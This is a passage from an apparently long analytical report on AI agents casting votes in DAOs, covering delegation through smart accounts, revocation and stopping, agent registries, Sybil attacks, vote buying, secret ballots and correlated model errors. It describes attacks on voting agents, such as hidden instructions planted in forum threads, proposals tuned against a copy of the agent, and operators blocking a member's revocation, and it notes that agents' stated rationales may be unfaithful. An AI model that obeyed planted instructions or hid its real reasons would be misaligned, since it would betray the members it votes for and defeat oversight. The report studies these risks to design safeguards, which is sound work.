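The block that contains each hash also records the time. Five hashes take up 160 bytes and use 6,400 gas at the late-2025 rate. The agent's 600 words of output would use about 160,000 gas, which is affordable for one agent, but the outputs of 10,000 agents would fill about 27 blocks. Text on a blockchain is also permanent, so a member couldn't remove a private detail that the agent included by mistake. If the text is stored off-chain instead, the hash is useless if the only copy of the file disappears, so several members should keep copies.

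Publishing an agent's rationale only after voting closes prevents it from influencing other agents that read the forum, and still leaves time for audits during the timelock. But people who rerun the model need the prompt and the output, so disputes would also have to wait until the timelock. With a zero-knowledge proof, the contract could check the ballot immediately while the prompt stayed secret.

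Publishing everything may expose the member, because thinking text can repeat parts of her mandate, such as her financial worries or her opinion of a colleague. The NEAR Foundation's draft roadmap includes "agent audits", in which members or trusted audit agents could verify the reasoning behind every decision while keeping it private. That would protect her, but everyone else would have to trust the auditor. She could instead keep private matters out of the prompt and accept a less personal agent.

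The operator shouldn't keep the prompt secret forever, though, because it might contain an instruction to leave something out of the model's reasons. Models are getting better at following such instructions.

### Proposals written for the prompt

A public prompt lets proposers test a proposal before submitting it. If the model is open-weight, they can run their own copy of the agent for pennies and rewrite the proposal until the copy votes "for". If each new wording has an independent 5% chance of changing the vote, 14 attempts give them about an even chance of success and 59 give them a 95% chance.

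A team that adds a delivery schedule because the agent's prompt asks for one has probably improved its proposal. Tailoring a proposal to the prompt is harmful when only the style changes, as with the formal tone that swayed the Gemma models. An auditor can check whether style affects the vote by having another model rewrite the proposal in plain language with the same facts, then running the agent many times on each version.

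Commit-then-reveal, the schedule for the prompt in the table above, is a partial answer. The team can't rehearse with the exact prompt, and members can still check afterwards that the operator didn't change it. But the method has several weaknesses:

- After the first reveal, the next team has the prompt. The operator can write a new one for each vote, but the member then has to approve every change or trust the operator to preserve her mandate.
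- Past votes and rationales show what the agent likes. In the tests by Cai and colleagues, rewritten proposals sometimes got past a detector even when the attacker didn't have its exact prompt.
- The operator knows the prompt and could sell it to the team.
- The operator might refuse to reveal it. By then the contract has counted the ballot, so the DAO can only take a deposit or bar the agent from later votes.

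### Human delegates' reasons

Nobody can verify a human delegate's stated reasons either. Rastogi cites an experiment in which people chose between faces and then received the one they had rejected. At most 26% noticed, and the rest justified a choice they had never made. Similarly, a delegate may believe they voted because of the budget when a friend's opinion swayed them. Unfaithful rationales are therefore a weak argument for preferring people to AI voters. An AI is easier to check in one way, because an auditor can run it 100 times with one fact changed, while a person asked again would remember the first version.

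When one model votes for thousands of members, a hidden preference can change all their votes at once. Suppose 1,000 members delegate their votes, and a hidden preference changes 5% of the votes cast for them. If they have 1,000 different delegates who err independently, about 50 ballots change on a typical proposal. If they all use one model with the same prompt and seed, all 1,000 ballots change together on about one proposal in 20. Voting power is often concentrated in a few human delegates too, but a popular model can vote in hundreds of DAOs at once.

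Proposers can't test a proposal on a copy of a human delegate before submitting it, and members can question that delegate in public and delegate their tokens to someone else if the answers are poor. An agent can also answer questions, but its answers may be no more faithful to how it decided than its published rationale. A DAO could reasonably require published thinking text and regular audits from an agent that serves thousands of members, but not from a personal agent that votes with one member's 400 tokens.

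## Whom the agent votes for and who can stop it

Two of the seven claims, 1 and 7, are about people rather than computation. Claim 1 is that the principal authorised the agent, and claim 7 is that nobody can secretly change the agent and a named person can stop it. Even a perfect proof of inference does not help establish either claim. None of the seven covers whether the agent votes as its principal would want.

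### Delegating through a smart account

Ordinary token delegation is all or nothing, as RareSkills' *ERC20 Votes* puts it. A smart account, which is a contract that holds the member's voting power and decides who may use it, allows finer limits:

1. She delegates her tokens to the account, which she controls with her main key.
2. The agent creates its own key, and she registers that key in the account along with its limits.
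3. To vote, the agent signs a ballot and sends it to the account.
4. The account checks the ballot against the limits. If it passes, the account casts it in the DAO's voting contract.

Besides the earlier limits on amount and time, the account could let the agent vote with only 20,000 of her 40,000 tokens. This works only if the DAO's contract accepts partial votes. OpenZeppelin, which publishes widely used contract code, offers a module for partial voting.

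A limit on which subjects the agent may vote on is the hardest to enforce, because a contract can't interpret a proposal's description. But it can check the instructions that the proposal would execute. In OpenZeppelin's standard contract, a proposal's number is a hash of those instructions and the description, so the account can require the agent to supply both, recompute the hash to confirm that they match the proposal, and read the amount it would spend. A rule such as "nothing that harms users' privacy" can't be checked this way, so it has to stay in the prompt, where the model may misjudge it.

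Developers have proposed several standards for such accounts. ERC-7579 divides an account into modules that its owner can replace separately, ERC-7715 defines how software requests permissions, and ERC-7710 covers delegation between contracts and lists AI agents as a use. All three were still drafts when Xia and colleagues reviewed them in May 2026. ERC-8118 would limit which functions an agent can use, for how long and how many times. It would also require the agent to sign its consent, so nobody could register someone else's agent as their own.

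The limits hold only if the code that enforces them is correct. Xia and colleagues cite an audit by the security company Quantstamp that found two serious flaws in one modular account. One flaw made all the temporary keys share the same permissions. In a voting account, a flaw like that could let a key meant only for votes on small grants vote on the DAO's constitution.

Public limits also help lobbyists, because a team that knows an agent can approve up to $3 million has no reason to ask for less. *ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026), also a draft, proposes keeping the policy secret and having the agent prove in zero knowledge that an action complies with it. But limits of any kind only exclude certain votes. In a discussion of *ERC-8370*, a draft on agents' mandates, one developer pointed out that an action can be within the agent's mandate and still be a bad decision.

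### Revoking the agent in time

Suppose the member learns on day six that the agent has misread the proposal. Withdrawing her token delegation would not affect this vote, because the contract has already fixed everyone's voting power. A reply in the OpenZeppelin forum thread *Do we need to delegate votes before a proposal is active?* explains that without this rule, Alice could vote with 10 tokens and then send them to Bob, who could vote with them again.

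A smart account avoids this problem. The account itself had the voting power when voting started, but it checks which keys may use that power each time a ballot is cast. If she removes the agent's key before the agent votes, the account will reject the agent's ballot and she can cast her own.

The account itself has to check whether its owner has revoked the agent's permission, because an operator controls the agent's network connection and could keep the agent from learning of the revocation. The operator could also watch for her revocation in the public queue of Ethereum transactions and pay a higher fee to get a ballot in first. To prevent this, the account could hold every ballot for 24 hours before casting it, the same delay that the earlier design used for disputes, so that she has time to cancel it. This helps only if she knows what the agent has chosen, so the account's software should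 send her a message with the agent's choice when the 24 hours begin.

Once the ballot has reached the voting contract, she can override it only if the contract allows that. An OpenZeppelin module allows it while the vote is live, but only with tokens that keep certain extra records. The Solana blockchain has a similar rule for validators, the companies that run its nodes and vote with coins other people have assigned to them. In an example from Solana's *For Stakers*, a validator has 1,000 coins, 800 of them from one person. If that person votes separately, the validator's vote counts for only 200.

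Overriding suits AI agents well because the member doesn't have to act before the agent does. Suppose an agent votes "for" with a million tokens from 25 members. If a member with 40,000 of those tokens overrides it with "against", the count becomes 960,000 to 40,000, and the other 24 members' votes don't change.

### What the registries record

Three recent standards are meant to help people find agents and keep records about them. According to the latest information available for each, none was final, but developers often adopt Ethereum standards while they are still drafts.

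*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes it. The reputation registry collects ratings, and the validation registry stores the results of independent checks. The first two have been running on Ethereum since January 2026. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026) reports that the editors of Ethereum's standards repository added ERC-8436 as a draft on 14 October and ERC-8444 a day later. ERC-8436 sets out how a group of agents, people or contracts can vote and hear appeals, with two registries for the group's policies, issues, ballots and results. ERC-8444 links entries in a directory of agent services to on-chain records, such as an agent's address or a token that represents a task on offer.

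| Record | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 identity | Who owns the entry, and which file it links to | That the agent works, or that any member authorised it |
| ERC-8004 rating | That some address posted a score | That the reviewer ever used the agent |
| ERC-8004 validation | That a chosen validator gave a result from 0 to 100 | That the validator is competent or independent |
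| ERC-8436 decision | Which ballots and result the group recorded | How an agent reached its choice, or that anyone carried out the decision |
| ERC-8444 link | Which on-chain record an entry refers to | That the agent or service behind it is any good |

A later text of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard includes a warning that the registry can't guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless. One critic in the standard's discussion thread called it fundamentally a list of service addresses and objected to the name "Trustless Agents". *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports the critic with data on 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service.

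The owner of an entry can also sell it. After an agent has built a record of 50 sensible votes, a buyer could attach a different model to the same number and keep the ratings.

Those ratings are easy to fake. An owner can't rate their own agent from the address that owns it, but they can from a second address. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of faking or ruining a reputation at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and under half a cent on the other two networks. They judged that 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum and 90.6% on Base were part of coordinated groups of fake accounts. Removing those reviewers left 86.8% of the rated agents on Base with no ratings.

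A single rating can be enough. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a new rating *v* moves the average to any target τ when

$$v=(n+1)\tau-nm$$

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. The contract would accept a single rating of about −155,000, which would bring that average down to zero. An earlier version of the standard limited scores to between 0 and 100, which would have prevented this, but the version in use has almost no limit. The standard assumes that people will count only reviewers they trust, so the attack works only on those who take the plain average. That assumption is reasonable, but it leaves each DAO to decide which reviewers to trust.

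The validation registry could be the most useful of the three for voting. A contract that checks zero-knowledge proofs could record its result there, next to the agent's number. But Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment on the main networks by May. Under the rules in the May text, the agent's owner or manager also chooses the validator, so a DAO would have to name the validators it accepts to prevent an operator from appointing a friend.

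ERC-8436 might suit a committee of agents and people who award small grants, since members would get a record of each decision and a way to appeal. But its registries don't move money, so the DAO's treasury contract has to read the recorded result and act on it.

### One person, many agents

Buterin's plan gives each person one agent. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) makes a similar proposal for whole countries, in which every citizen's agent would vote on each law according to its owner's views, and the owner could step in. A blockchain can't enforce a limit of one agent per person because it records addresses, not people. Xiong and colleagues found that 446 transactions had created 15,607 of Ethereum's agent entries, nearly half the total.

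In ordinary token voting, splitting tokens among wallets doesn't matter much, as 40,000 tokens have the same weight in one wallet or in a hundred. It matters when a DAO tries to reduce the power of large holders, for example by giving each wallet the square root of its tokens in votes. A member with 40,000 tokens in one wallet then gets 200 votes. If she splits them among 100 wallets of 400, each wallet gets 20 votes, for a total of 2,000. Posing as many people to gain influence is called a Sybil attack, and AI agents make it easier because they can post different reasons in a different style for each of the 100 wallets.

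Proof-of-personhood schemes try to give each human exactly one credential. *Democratic Voting in DAOs* (Ford, 2026) describes a version that relies on people having only one body. Everyone enters a hall before a deadline, the doors close, and each person receives one token on the way out. Many halls can do this at the same time, so nobody can attend two. Encointer, a project in Zurich, uses such meetings. Idena, an online network, instead had its users solve puzzles designed to be hard for machines, all at the same time and within two minutes.

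Two in-person meetings a year of two hours each would take less time than reading a DAO's proposals, but DAO members live all over the world, and the meetings would exclude those who can't travel or don't want to show their faces. Online puzzles avoid the travel, but AI models are now much better at puzzles than they were when Idena started in 2019.

Ford reports that Idena's puzzles seemed to keep out automated accounts between 2019 and 2022, but that pools that paid real people to take part came to dominate the network. Each account had a person behind it, but the pool's operator controlled it. The operator of a voting agent could likewise pay people for their credentials and run all their agents with one prompt, and a personhood check would accept them all.

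*Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)*, a draft on an Ethereum research forum, would let an agent prove that it acts for a verified human without revealing who that person is. This would keep out agents with no human principal. To count each person only once, the DAO would also need each person to have a single fixed number per vote, which the solo developer's test voting system described earlier failed to enforce.

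Xia and colleagues consider defining an agent's uniqueness by its model, by a statement from its operator or by a deposit. None of these can replace a personhood credential. A thousand members may reasonably use the same model. A statement from the operator requires trust in the operator. Someone who can afford 100 deposits gets 100 agents, which again gives more power to the rich.

### Whether the agent shares the member's values

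Even an agent authorised by a real person can vote against her wishes. The simplest way to give it her values is a questionnaire. She might choose between pairs of options, such as spending $2 million on developers or keeping it in reserve, and sign her answers, which then become part of the agent's prompt. She can read and correct them at any time. But a few dozen answers leave out many of her views, and a proposal often combines things she likes with things she doesn't.

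Fine-tuning, or training the model further on a member's messages and votes, could capture preferences she never put into words. But it needs examples, and a member who wants an agent because she rarely votes will have few. She also can't read her preferences in the fine-tuned model, since they are spread over billions of parameters.

Lavi asks what the agent should be faithful to. Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues had earlier built "digital twins" from a person's demographic details and choices between pairs of policies. Lavi prefers the model of a lawyer, who serves a client's interests with knowledge that the client lacks. In the $2 million vote, if the member would have skimmed the proposal and voted "for", a good twin does the same, but a good lawyer reads reply 31, learns of last year's wasted grant and votes "against". The member would probably prefer the lawyer here, but the lawyer's fidelity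 is harder to measure because she has to read the evidence herself to judge each vote.

Lavi offers no measurements for either kind, but a member can test her own agent. She votes on 50 proposals without looking at the agent's choices, then compares her votes with the agent's. The numbers below are invented.

| Her vote | Proposals | Agent agreed |
|---|---|---|
| For | 42 | 40 |
| Against | 8 | 3 |
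| Total | 50 | 43 |

The agent agreed with her on 86% of the proposals, but a program that always voted "for" would have agreed on 84%. The agent voted with her on only three of the eight proposals she opposed, and those are the votes where she most needs it. Averaging its agreement rates for the proposals she supported and the ones she opposed gives 66%, compared with 50% for the program that always votes "for". The sample is only 50 proposals, so the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is wide, running from about 74% to 93%.

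She should use new proposals for this test, because the model's training data may include old ones and how they turned out. She should also vote on some of them twice, a few weeks apart. If she changes her vote on one in ten, no agent can be expected to match her on much more than nine in ten.

### Proofs of training

If an operator does the fine-tuning, the member might want evidence that they used her data and nothing else. Training repeats one step many times. In its basic form, the step is

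$$W_{i+1}=W_i-\eta\,\nabla L(W_i,D_i)$$

Here *W*ᵢ is the model's weights before the step and *D*ᵢ is a small batch of her data. *L* measures how badly the model predicts that batch, ∇*L* shows how *L* changes with each weight, and η sets the size of the adjustment. A proof of training shows that someone started from committed weights, applied this step to committed data the stated number of times and ended with the new weights.

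Kaizen, a system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, produces such proofs for deep neural networks. It proves each training step with a relative of the sumcheck protocol, and each proof also covers the previous step's proof, so the work of checking doesn't grow with the number of steps. Xia and colleagues give its proof size as 1.63 MB. They also cite a system by Garg and colleagues that proves the training of logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model. As of May 2026, they knew of no work that connected a proof of training to a proof of inference. The obvious way to connect them is to have the training proof end with the same hash of the weights that the inference proof starts from. Both proofs would then have to use the same integer version of the model.

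Such a proof would prevent some kinds of cheating. If the member had signed the hash of her data, for example, an operator couldn't secretly add 200 examples that praise a certain team. But the proof shows only that the operator followed the procedure, and the model could still learn the wrong lesson from her data. If she opposed three proposals because of their budgets, and all three happened to come from new teams, the model might learn to reject new teams. The proof would still be valid, and only a test like the one above could reveal the error.

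A questionnaire in the prompt is therefore better for most members, because it needs no proof of training and everyone can use the same public weights.

### Changing or stopping the agent

Updating the agent involves the same trade-off as replacing a proof's verifier: whoever can make quick changes can abuse that power, and slow changes leave known flaws in place. The way out is to make stopping the agent quick and changing it slow. One workable scheme is:

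| Action | Who decides | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Change one member's mandate | That member | None, but it applies from the next vote |
| Change the shared model, prompt or code | The members who use the agent | 14 days, with the new hashes published |
| Stop the agent | Any one of several named people | None |
| Restart the agent unchanged | A majority of those people | 24 hours |

During the 14 days, members can run the new version on past proposals, compare its votes with the old version's, and leave if they dislike the difference. The scheme needs a contract that lists the approved hashes. If the voting key is held in hardware, as in NEAR's design, the contract can reject ballots from any version whose hash is not listed.

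Anyone who can stop the agent also has power over the result. An hour before a vote closes, they could stop an agent that votes on behalf of 10,000 members, leaving most of them too little time to vote themselves. The power to stop the agent should therefore expire after one vote, and the account should let members cast their own ballots.

The DAO also has to decide what a stopped agent does, because casting an "abstain" ballot and casting none can have different results. Many contracts count "for" and "abstain" towards the quorum but not "against". Suppose the quorum is 3 million and a proposal has 2.9 million votes for it and 1 million against. If a stopped agent with 200,000 tokens abstains, the proposal meets the quorum and passes, but if the agent casts no ballot, the proposal fails. Casting no ballot is probably the better default because it is closer to having no agent.

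Once a proposal has passed, only a veto or some other power to cancel can stop it. Outside callers can't use the general cancellation function in OpenZeppelin's standard contract, so developers who want a veto must open it themselves and choose who may use it. Not every DAO has a timelock to delay execution. Tally's *OpenZeppelin Governor* puts the delay at two days in most systems and notes that the contract also works without one. The delay is meant to let users who object to a proposal withdraw their money. That works for customers of a lending market, but DAO members usually can't withdraw their share of a treasury.

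A DAO could also cap the voting power of AI agents. The cap would need to be lower than one might expect because so few people vote. In the median DAO that Madhwal and colleagues studied, voters used 4.3% of all tokens. At that turnout, an agent with 1% of all tokens would cast nearly a quarter of the votes.

A cap is harder to enforce than to choose, because a ballot from an AI looks the same as one from a person. The cap therefore applies only to agents that declare themselves, and an operator who reaches the limit can open a second address or stop declaring. Xia and colleagues argue more generally that nobody can limit each agent's influence without first establishing which agents are distinct. A cap is still useful for an agent that the DAO itself offers to members, because the delegation contract can reject new tokens once the agent reaches the limit. That would at least prevent the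 DAO from accidentally creating a dominant voter itself.

### Who chooses the rules

Every safeguard in this scheme depends on an earlier human decision. Somebody chose the model, wrote the questionnaire, approved the validators and named the people who can stop the agent. A DAO can put these decisions to a vote, but if agents cast most of the ballots, they will be voting on their own rules. An agent whose mandate is to increase its owner's influence might reasonably support a higher cap on agents. Members can reduce this risk by setting their smart accounts to reject agents' ballots on proposals to change the list of approved versions, the cap or the veto. Members would then have to vote on those proposals themselves, and few would do so given current turnout.

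Lavi finds the same difficulty at the level of a country. Somebody powerful would have to set up the system of agents and then step aside, and people who seek power seldom give it up. Lavi calls this the most pressing worry about the proposal and offers no real solution, arguing only that a system nobody develops will certainly never be used. DAOs are somewhat better placed, because a member can adopt an agent without permission from those in charge.

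One option is an agent that nobody can change. BlockEden.xyz's *ERC-8220 and the Immutable Seal* (2026) describes a draft, posted on an Ethereum developers' forum in April 2026, that proposes an "immutable seal" for AI governance. For a voting agent, sealing could mean fixing the hashes of the model, prompt and code in a contract with no function for replacing them. Nobody could then update the agent secretly, or bribe or threaten the operator into updating it.

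But people still have to pick the model and write the prompt before the agent is sealed, and they have more power than an ordinary operator because later members can't correct their choices. The agent would keep any bias or weakness it had at the start. Attackers could practise on a copy for years, and a hidden instruction that worked once would work every time. The DAO would also change, and a prompt written for a small exchange may make little sense after the exchange has become a lending market.

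A member can still stop using a sealed agent by revoking its key, and this protects her better than the seal does. She could combine both protections by accepting only sealed versions and giving each one permission to vote for six months. Nobody could alter the agent during that time, and when the permission expired she would have to look at its votes and choose again.

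## Secret ballots, vote buying and agents that vote alike

An auditor checking an agent's vote and a briber buying it need the same evidence. Suppose the team that wants the $2 million offers the member $50 for her agent's vote, but neither trusts the other to keep the deal. A proof of the agent's prompt and model removes the need for that trust, because the team can check that the prompt favours its proposals and a contract can pay her when the ballot arrives.

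With public ballots, a vote buyer hardly needs the agent's proof, because the blockchain already shows how the member voted. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites Votium, an active marketplace for votes, as evidence that contracts can buy votes and check delivery. It adds that vote buying may well be legal in DAOs. Agents make two further kinds of sale possible. A member who can't revoke her agent or change its mandate can sell a year of votes in advance. In a secret vote, a member can also use the agent's proof to show a briber how she voted, which secrecy is supposed to prevent.

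### Dark DAOs

Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, built a working prototype of a "Dark DAO", an organisation that secretly buys votes in other DAOs. It runs on Oasis Sapphire, a blockchain whose contracts run inside TEEs:

1. A contract in the TEE creates an Ethereum key for the seller. She moves her tokens to its address, but never gets the key itself.
2. A briber deposits money and specifies a vote.
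3. If she accepts, the contract pays her and lets the briber use the key for that vote only. She can still use it for everything else, such as moving her tokens.
4. The briber casts the ballot, which looks like any other.

The researchers call this restriction "key encumbrance". On Snapshot, a voter can normally replace a ballot until the poll closes, but this seller can't, because the contract won't sign a new one. Setting up the account and selling one vote cost her about a third of a cent in fees at October 2023 prices. *Liquefaction* (2024) describes a similar system in which the seller also can't override the sold vote.

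An attested voting agent has nearly the same design. Its key also stays in a TEE, and a fixed program decides what the key may sign. The main difference is that a language model, rather than a briber, chooses the vote. A prompt that names the briber's proposals would remove most of that difference.

Dark DAOs could also make a very cheap kind of bribe practical. Suppose 1,001 people have one vote each and would each lose $100 if a proposal passed. A briber promises everyone a cent for voting "for", plus $100 if their vote is decisive. Each voter ends up a cent better off by accepting, whatever the others do. If all accept, the proposal passes by 1,001 to 0, no single vote is decisive, and the briber pays $10.01 in total, while the voters lose over $100,000 between them. The briber needs about $50,000 on deposit to make the promise credible, because a result of 501 to 500 would make 501 votes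 decisive. An agent instructed to maximise its owner's income might accept such a bribe even though a person might refuse it out of principle or suspicion.

In 2023 Austgen and colleagues did not consider Dark DAOs a current threat, because a briber could instead approach the few large holders who control most DAOs. If voting power were spread more widely, a briber would have to reach many small holders, but would pay less per token because each has little influence on the result. AI agents that bring small holders into voting could therefore make large-scale vote buying more attractive.

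Those holders may also prefer the money. In a second prototype, holders exchange their tokens for new ones that keep the financial value but not the vote. A contract auctions the votes and shares the income among the holders. Someone who never reads proposals could choose between this income and an AI agent that votes more carefully but earns them nothing.

Checking that every voter is a real person would not stop this. Under the square-root rule described earlier, a holder with 256 tokens has 16 votes. If she lends 4 tokens to each of 63 bribed people and keeps 4, all 64 accounts, including hers, have 2 votes each, or 128 in total. The Dark DAO makes sure the borrowers vote as she wants and return the tokens.

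As a defence, Austgen and colleagues suggest that DAOs require a proof of "complete knowledge", which shows that someone outside the TEE has had access to the whole key. An encumbered key fails this test, but so does the key of an honest agent that keeps it in attested hardware. A DAO could apply the test only to the member's main key and let her revoke the agent at any time. A briber then couldn't safely buy a year of votes in advance, but could still pay after each public ballot, so the DAO would also need secret ballots.

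### Four ways to hide a vote

The most widely used system, Shutter's shielded voting, hides ballots only until the vote closes. A committee of "Keypers" creates an encryption key for each proposal, and voters encrypt their choices with it. After the vote closes, once enough Keypers have released their shares of the decryption key, anyone can decrypt and recount the ballots. PSE's *State of Private Voting 2026* reports that more than 850 DAOs have used shielded voting on Snapshot since 2022, for over 5,500 proposals.

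This stops voters and their agents from following the early results, but a briber can still see who voted as agreed once voting closes. Hiding the tally can also make it harder to organise against an attack, as members of the lending platform Compound did in 2024 when they called on others to vote down a malicious proposal. PSE considers such cases too rare to outweigh the benefits.

MACI, short for Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure, makes a voter's evidence worthless to a briber. Suppose the member has registered voting key A:

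1. She sends an encrypted message that replaces key A with key B.
2. She sends a ballot for the briber's option, signed with key A, and shows it to the briber.
3. She votes the way she wants with key B.

The count ignores the ballot signed with key A. The briber can't tell, because the message that replaced the key is encrypted. A coordinator decrypts the messages, counts the valid ballots and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the total is correct. The coordinator can't falsify the result, but can refuse to publish it and can see every vote. PSE's *2025 Roadmap* acknowledges that the coordinator could therefore collude with bribers, and proposes dividing the role among several parties or running it in a TEE.

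MACI also assumes that the voter can secretly change her key. A seller whose key is in a Dark DAO can't do that, and an attested agent can't either if its published program sends exactly one ballot and never changes keys. A briber could then check the same attestation that reassures an auditor and learn that the ballot is final.

CRISP removes the coordinator by adding up ballots while they are encrypted. In a simplified version, three people vote 1, 0 and 1, and each adds a secret number to their vote (37, 52 and 81). They publish the results, 38, 52 and 82, which total 172. If the committee reveals only that the secret numbers total 170, everyone can work out that there were two "for" votes, but not who cast them. CRISP also lets anyone add an encrypted zero to another person's ballot. This changes how the ballot looks but not the vote, so a briber can't match the final version to the one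 the voter showed them.

Aragon, which makes software for DAOs, offers CRISP on a test network and links it to a DAO's payments. The network behind CRISP is now called Interfold, and CoinMarketCap's *What is The Interfold (FOLD)?* dates the launch of an early version of its main network to 19 August 2026.

Shutter's permanent shielded voting also reveals only the total. Shutter's *Permanent Shielded Voting is Coming to Snapshot* announced plans to offer it to all DAOs on Snapshot. A research prototype called Kite hides which delegate a member has chosen, even from the delegate. The assessments in this table are largely PSE's.

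| System | Who could see a ballot | Can a voter prove her choice to a briber? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutter, temporary | Colluding Keypers during the vote, everyone afterwards | Yes, after the close | Widely used on Snapshot |
| Shutter, permanent | Colluding Keypers | Yes | Prototype |
| MACI | The coordinator | Not without the coordinator's help | Several funding rounds |
| CRISP | Colluding committee members | No, if others alter enough ballots | Test network for DAO votes |
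| Kite | The authority that decrypts the total | Yes, she can prove whom she chose | Prototype |

### Proving where a hidden ballot came from

Secret voting creates a new problem for people who delegate. A delegate can publicly support one option and secretly vote for the other. PSE suggests that delegates should simply vote in public, as members of parliament usually do. An AI agent could instead prove that its hidden ballot came from an approved program. In the notation used earlier, the agent would publish an encrypted ballot *e* and prove that

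$$\exists\,P,y,s:\; c_P=\mathrm{Com}(P),\quad y=F(W,P,X,r),\quad e=\mathrm{Enc}(y,s)$$

Here *s* is the random number used in the encryption. The proof shows, without revealing the vote, that running the public model *W* on the committed prompt *P* with the inputs *X* and seed *r* produced the vote encrypted in *e*. The proof also has to cover the proposal's number and the voting weight, or it would have the same gaps as the test voting system described earlier.

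If an agent's model, prompt, inputs and seed are all public, anyone can run it and find out how it voted, so a secret ballot requires a secret prompt. This means outsiders can't check the ballot by rerunning the model, and the agent can't publish its prompt and reasons after voting closes. Even if the prompt is secret, an outsider can guess the vote if the model votes "for" with 95 out of 100 plausible prompts. The operator can also read the vote before it is encrypted, unless the agent runs in a TEE.

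The member could still sell her vote by showing a briber *P* and *s*. To prevent this, the system could let her secretly replace the agent's ballot, as in MACI, so the briber could not tell whether the agent's vote had counted. The proof would then show an auditor only that the final ballot came from either the approved program or its owner, both of which are entitled to cast it.

### One thousand holders, one model

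Agents can also vote as a bloc without any bribery. Fábrega and colleagues measure such blocs with voting-bloc entropy (VBE). They group voters whose interests align, then measure how evenly the tokens are spread among the groups. In the simplest version, only the largest bloc matters:

$$\mathrm{VBE}=-\log_2\left(\frac{\text{tokens in the largest bloc}}{\text{all tokens}}\right)$$

A score of 1 corresponds to two equal blocs, a score of 2 to four, and so on. Suppose 1,000 holders each have the same number of tokens.

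| How they vote | Largest bloc | VBE |
|---|---|---|
| All independently | 0.1% | 9.97 |
| With five different models, 200 holders each | 20% | 2.32 |
| The same, but two of the models always agree | 40% | 1.32 |
| 600 with one model, the rest independently | 60% | 0.74 |
| All with one model and prompt | 100% | 0 |

A measure based on wallets would give 9.97 in every row. Whether voters are independent affects how good their decisions are. If 1,000 independent voters each have a 60% chance of judging a proposal correctly, the majority will almost certainly be right, but if they all copy one model that is right 60% of the time, the majority is right only that often.

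Nobody can observe interests directly, so Fábrega and colleagues estimate the blocs from voting records. For the exchange Uniswap, the average score was 0.78 in preliminary polls, which corresponds to a largest bloc with about 58% of the tokens, and 0.66 in binding votes, which corresponds to about 63%. They expected the score to drop because the polls are meant to build agreement before the binding vote.

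This method assumes that people's votes reveal their interests, which may not be true when agents cast those votes. If a thousand people who want different things all used one model with one prompt, their voting records would be identical and the estimated score would be zero. For a DAO that worries about depending on a single model, the score from voting records is the more useful one.

VBE can also rise while one AI model takes over the voting. Fábrega and colleagues count people who don't vote as a bloc, the "inactivity whale". Madhwal and colleagues found a median turnout of 4.3% of tokens. At that turnout, the inactive bloc holds 95.7% of tokens and VBE is only 0.06. Suppose one model then starts voting for half of all tokens, all previously inactive. The largest bloc is now the model's, with 50% of tokens, so VBE rises to 1, even though the model casts 92% of the votes. A DAO should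 therefore also calculate VBE for only the votes cast, which in this example would be 0.12.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of results, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A DAO that picks the five most accurate models may therefore get less varied mistakes than one that picks five less accurate models.

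*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculates how many independent votes a panel of models is really worth. If the errors of any two models have an average correlation of φ, then *k* models are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

The nine models' errors were correlated (φ = 0.391), so together the models were worth only 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth less than 2.6 independent votes.

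A majority vote can do worse than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

How often models fail together varies by subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems were missed by every model tested, but that none of 130 graduate-level science questions was missed by all 52 models. Multiple-choice tests may also exaggerate how similar models are. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that the largest shared pattern among 24 models, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer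 letters, and that this pattern came mainly from one small model. Ballot options are also listed in an order, so a DAO should test whether an agent's vote changes when "against" comes first.

These tests have answer keys, unlike most DAO votes, so their figures can't predict how often voting agents would agree. A DAO could run several models on its own past proposals and compare the results.

Shared judgements can also lead many organisations to reject the same applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to invite the top quarter of applicants for an interview. About 20% of applicants got no invitations, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently at random. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unqualified. But if one DAO wrongly rejects a software team, other DAOs may reject it too, even if they use different models.

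### Valid ballots with a common weakness

Suppose 1,000 members each have their own agent, signing key and mandate, but all the agents run the same model. One hidden instruction in the forum thread could change 700 votes on the $2 million payment, and every ballot would still have a valid proof. Separate mandates may protect some members, but the team can test the instruction on many likely mandates before posting it.

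The company that trained the model could have even more influence. If it trained the model to favour its partners, it could sway every agent without contacting any operator.

If every agent takes its random seed from the same block hash, agents with the same model, prompt and inputs all cast the same vote. Hashing the block hash together with each member's address would take almost no extra work and would give every agent a different seed that outsiders could still check. If the model votes "for" in 60% of runs, about 600 of 1,000 such agents would then vote "for", instead of all or none. This makes a close decision depend less on chance, but doesn't remove a bias that appears in every run.

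Other remedies cost more:

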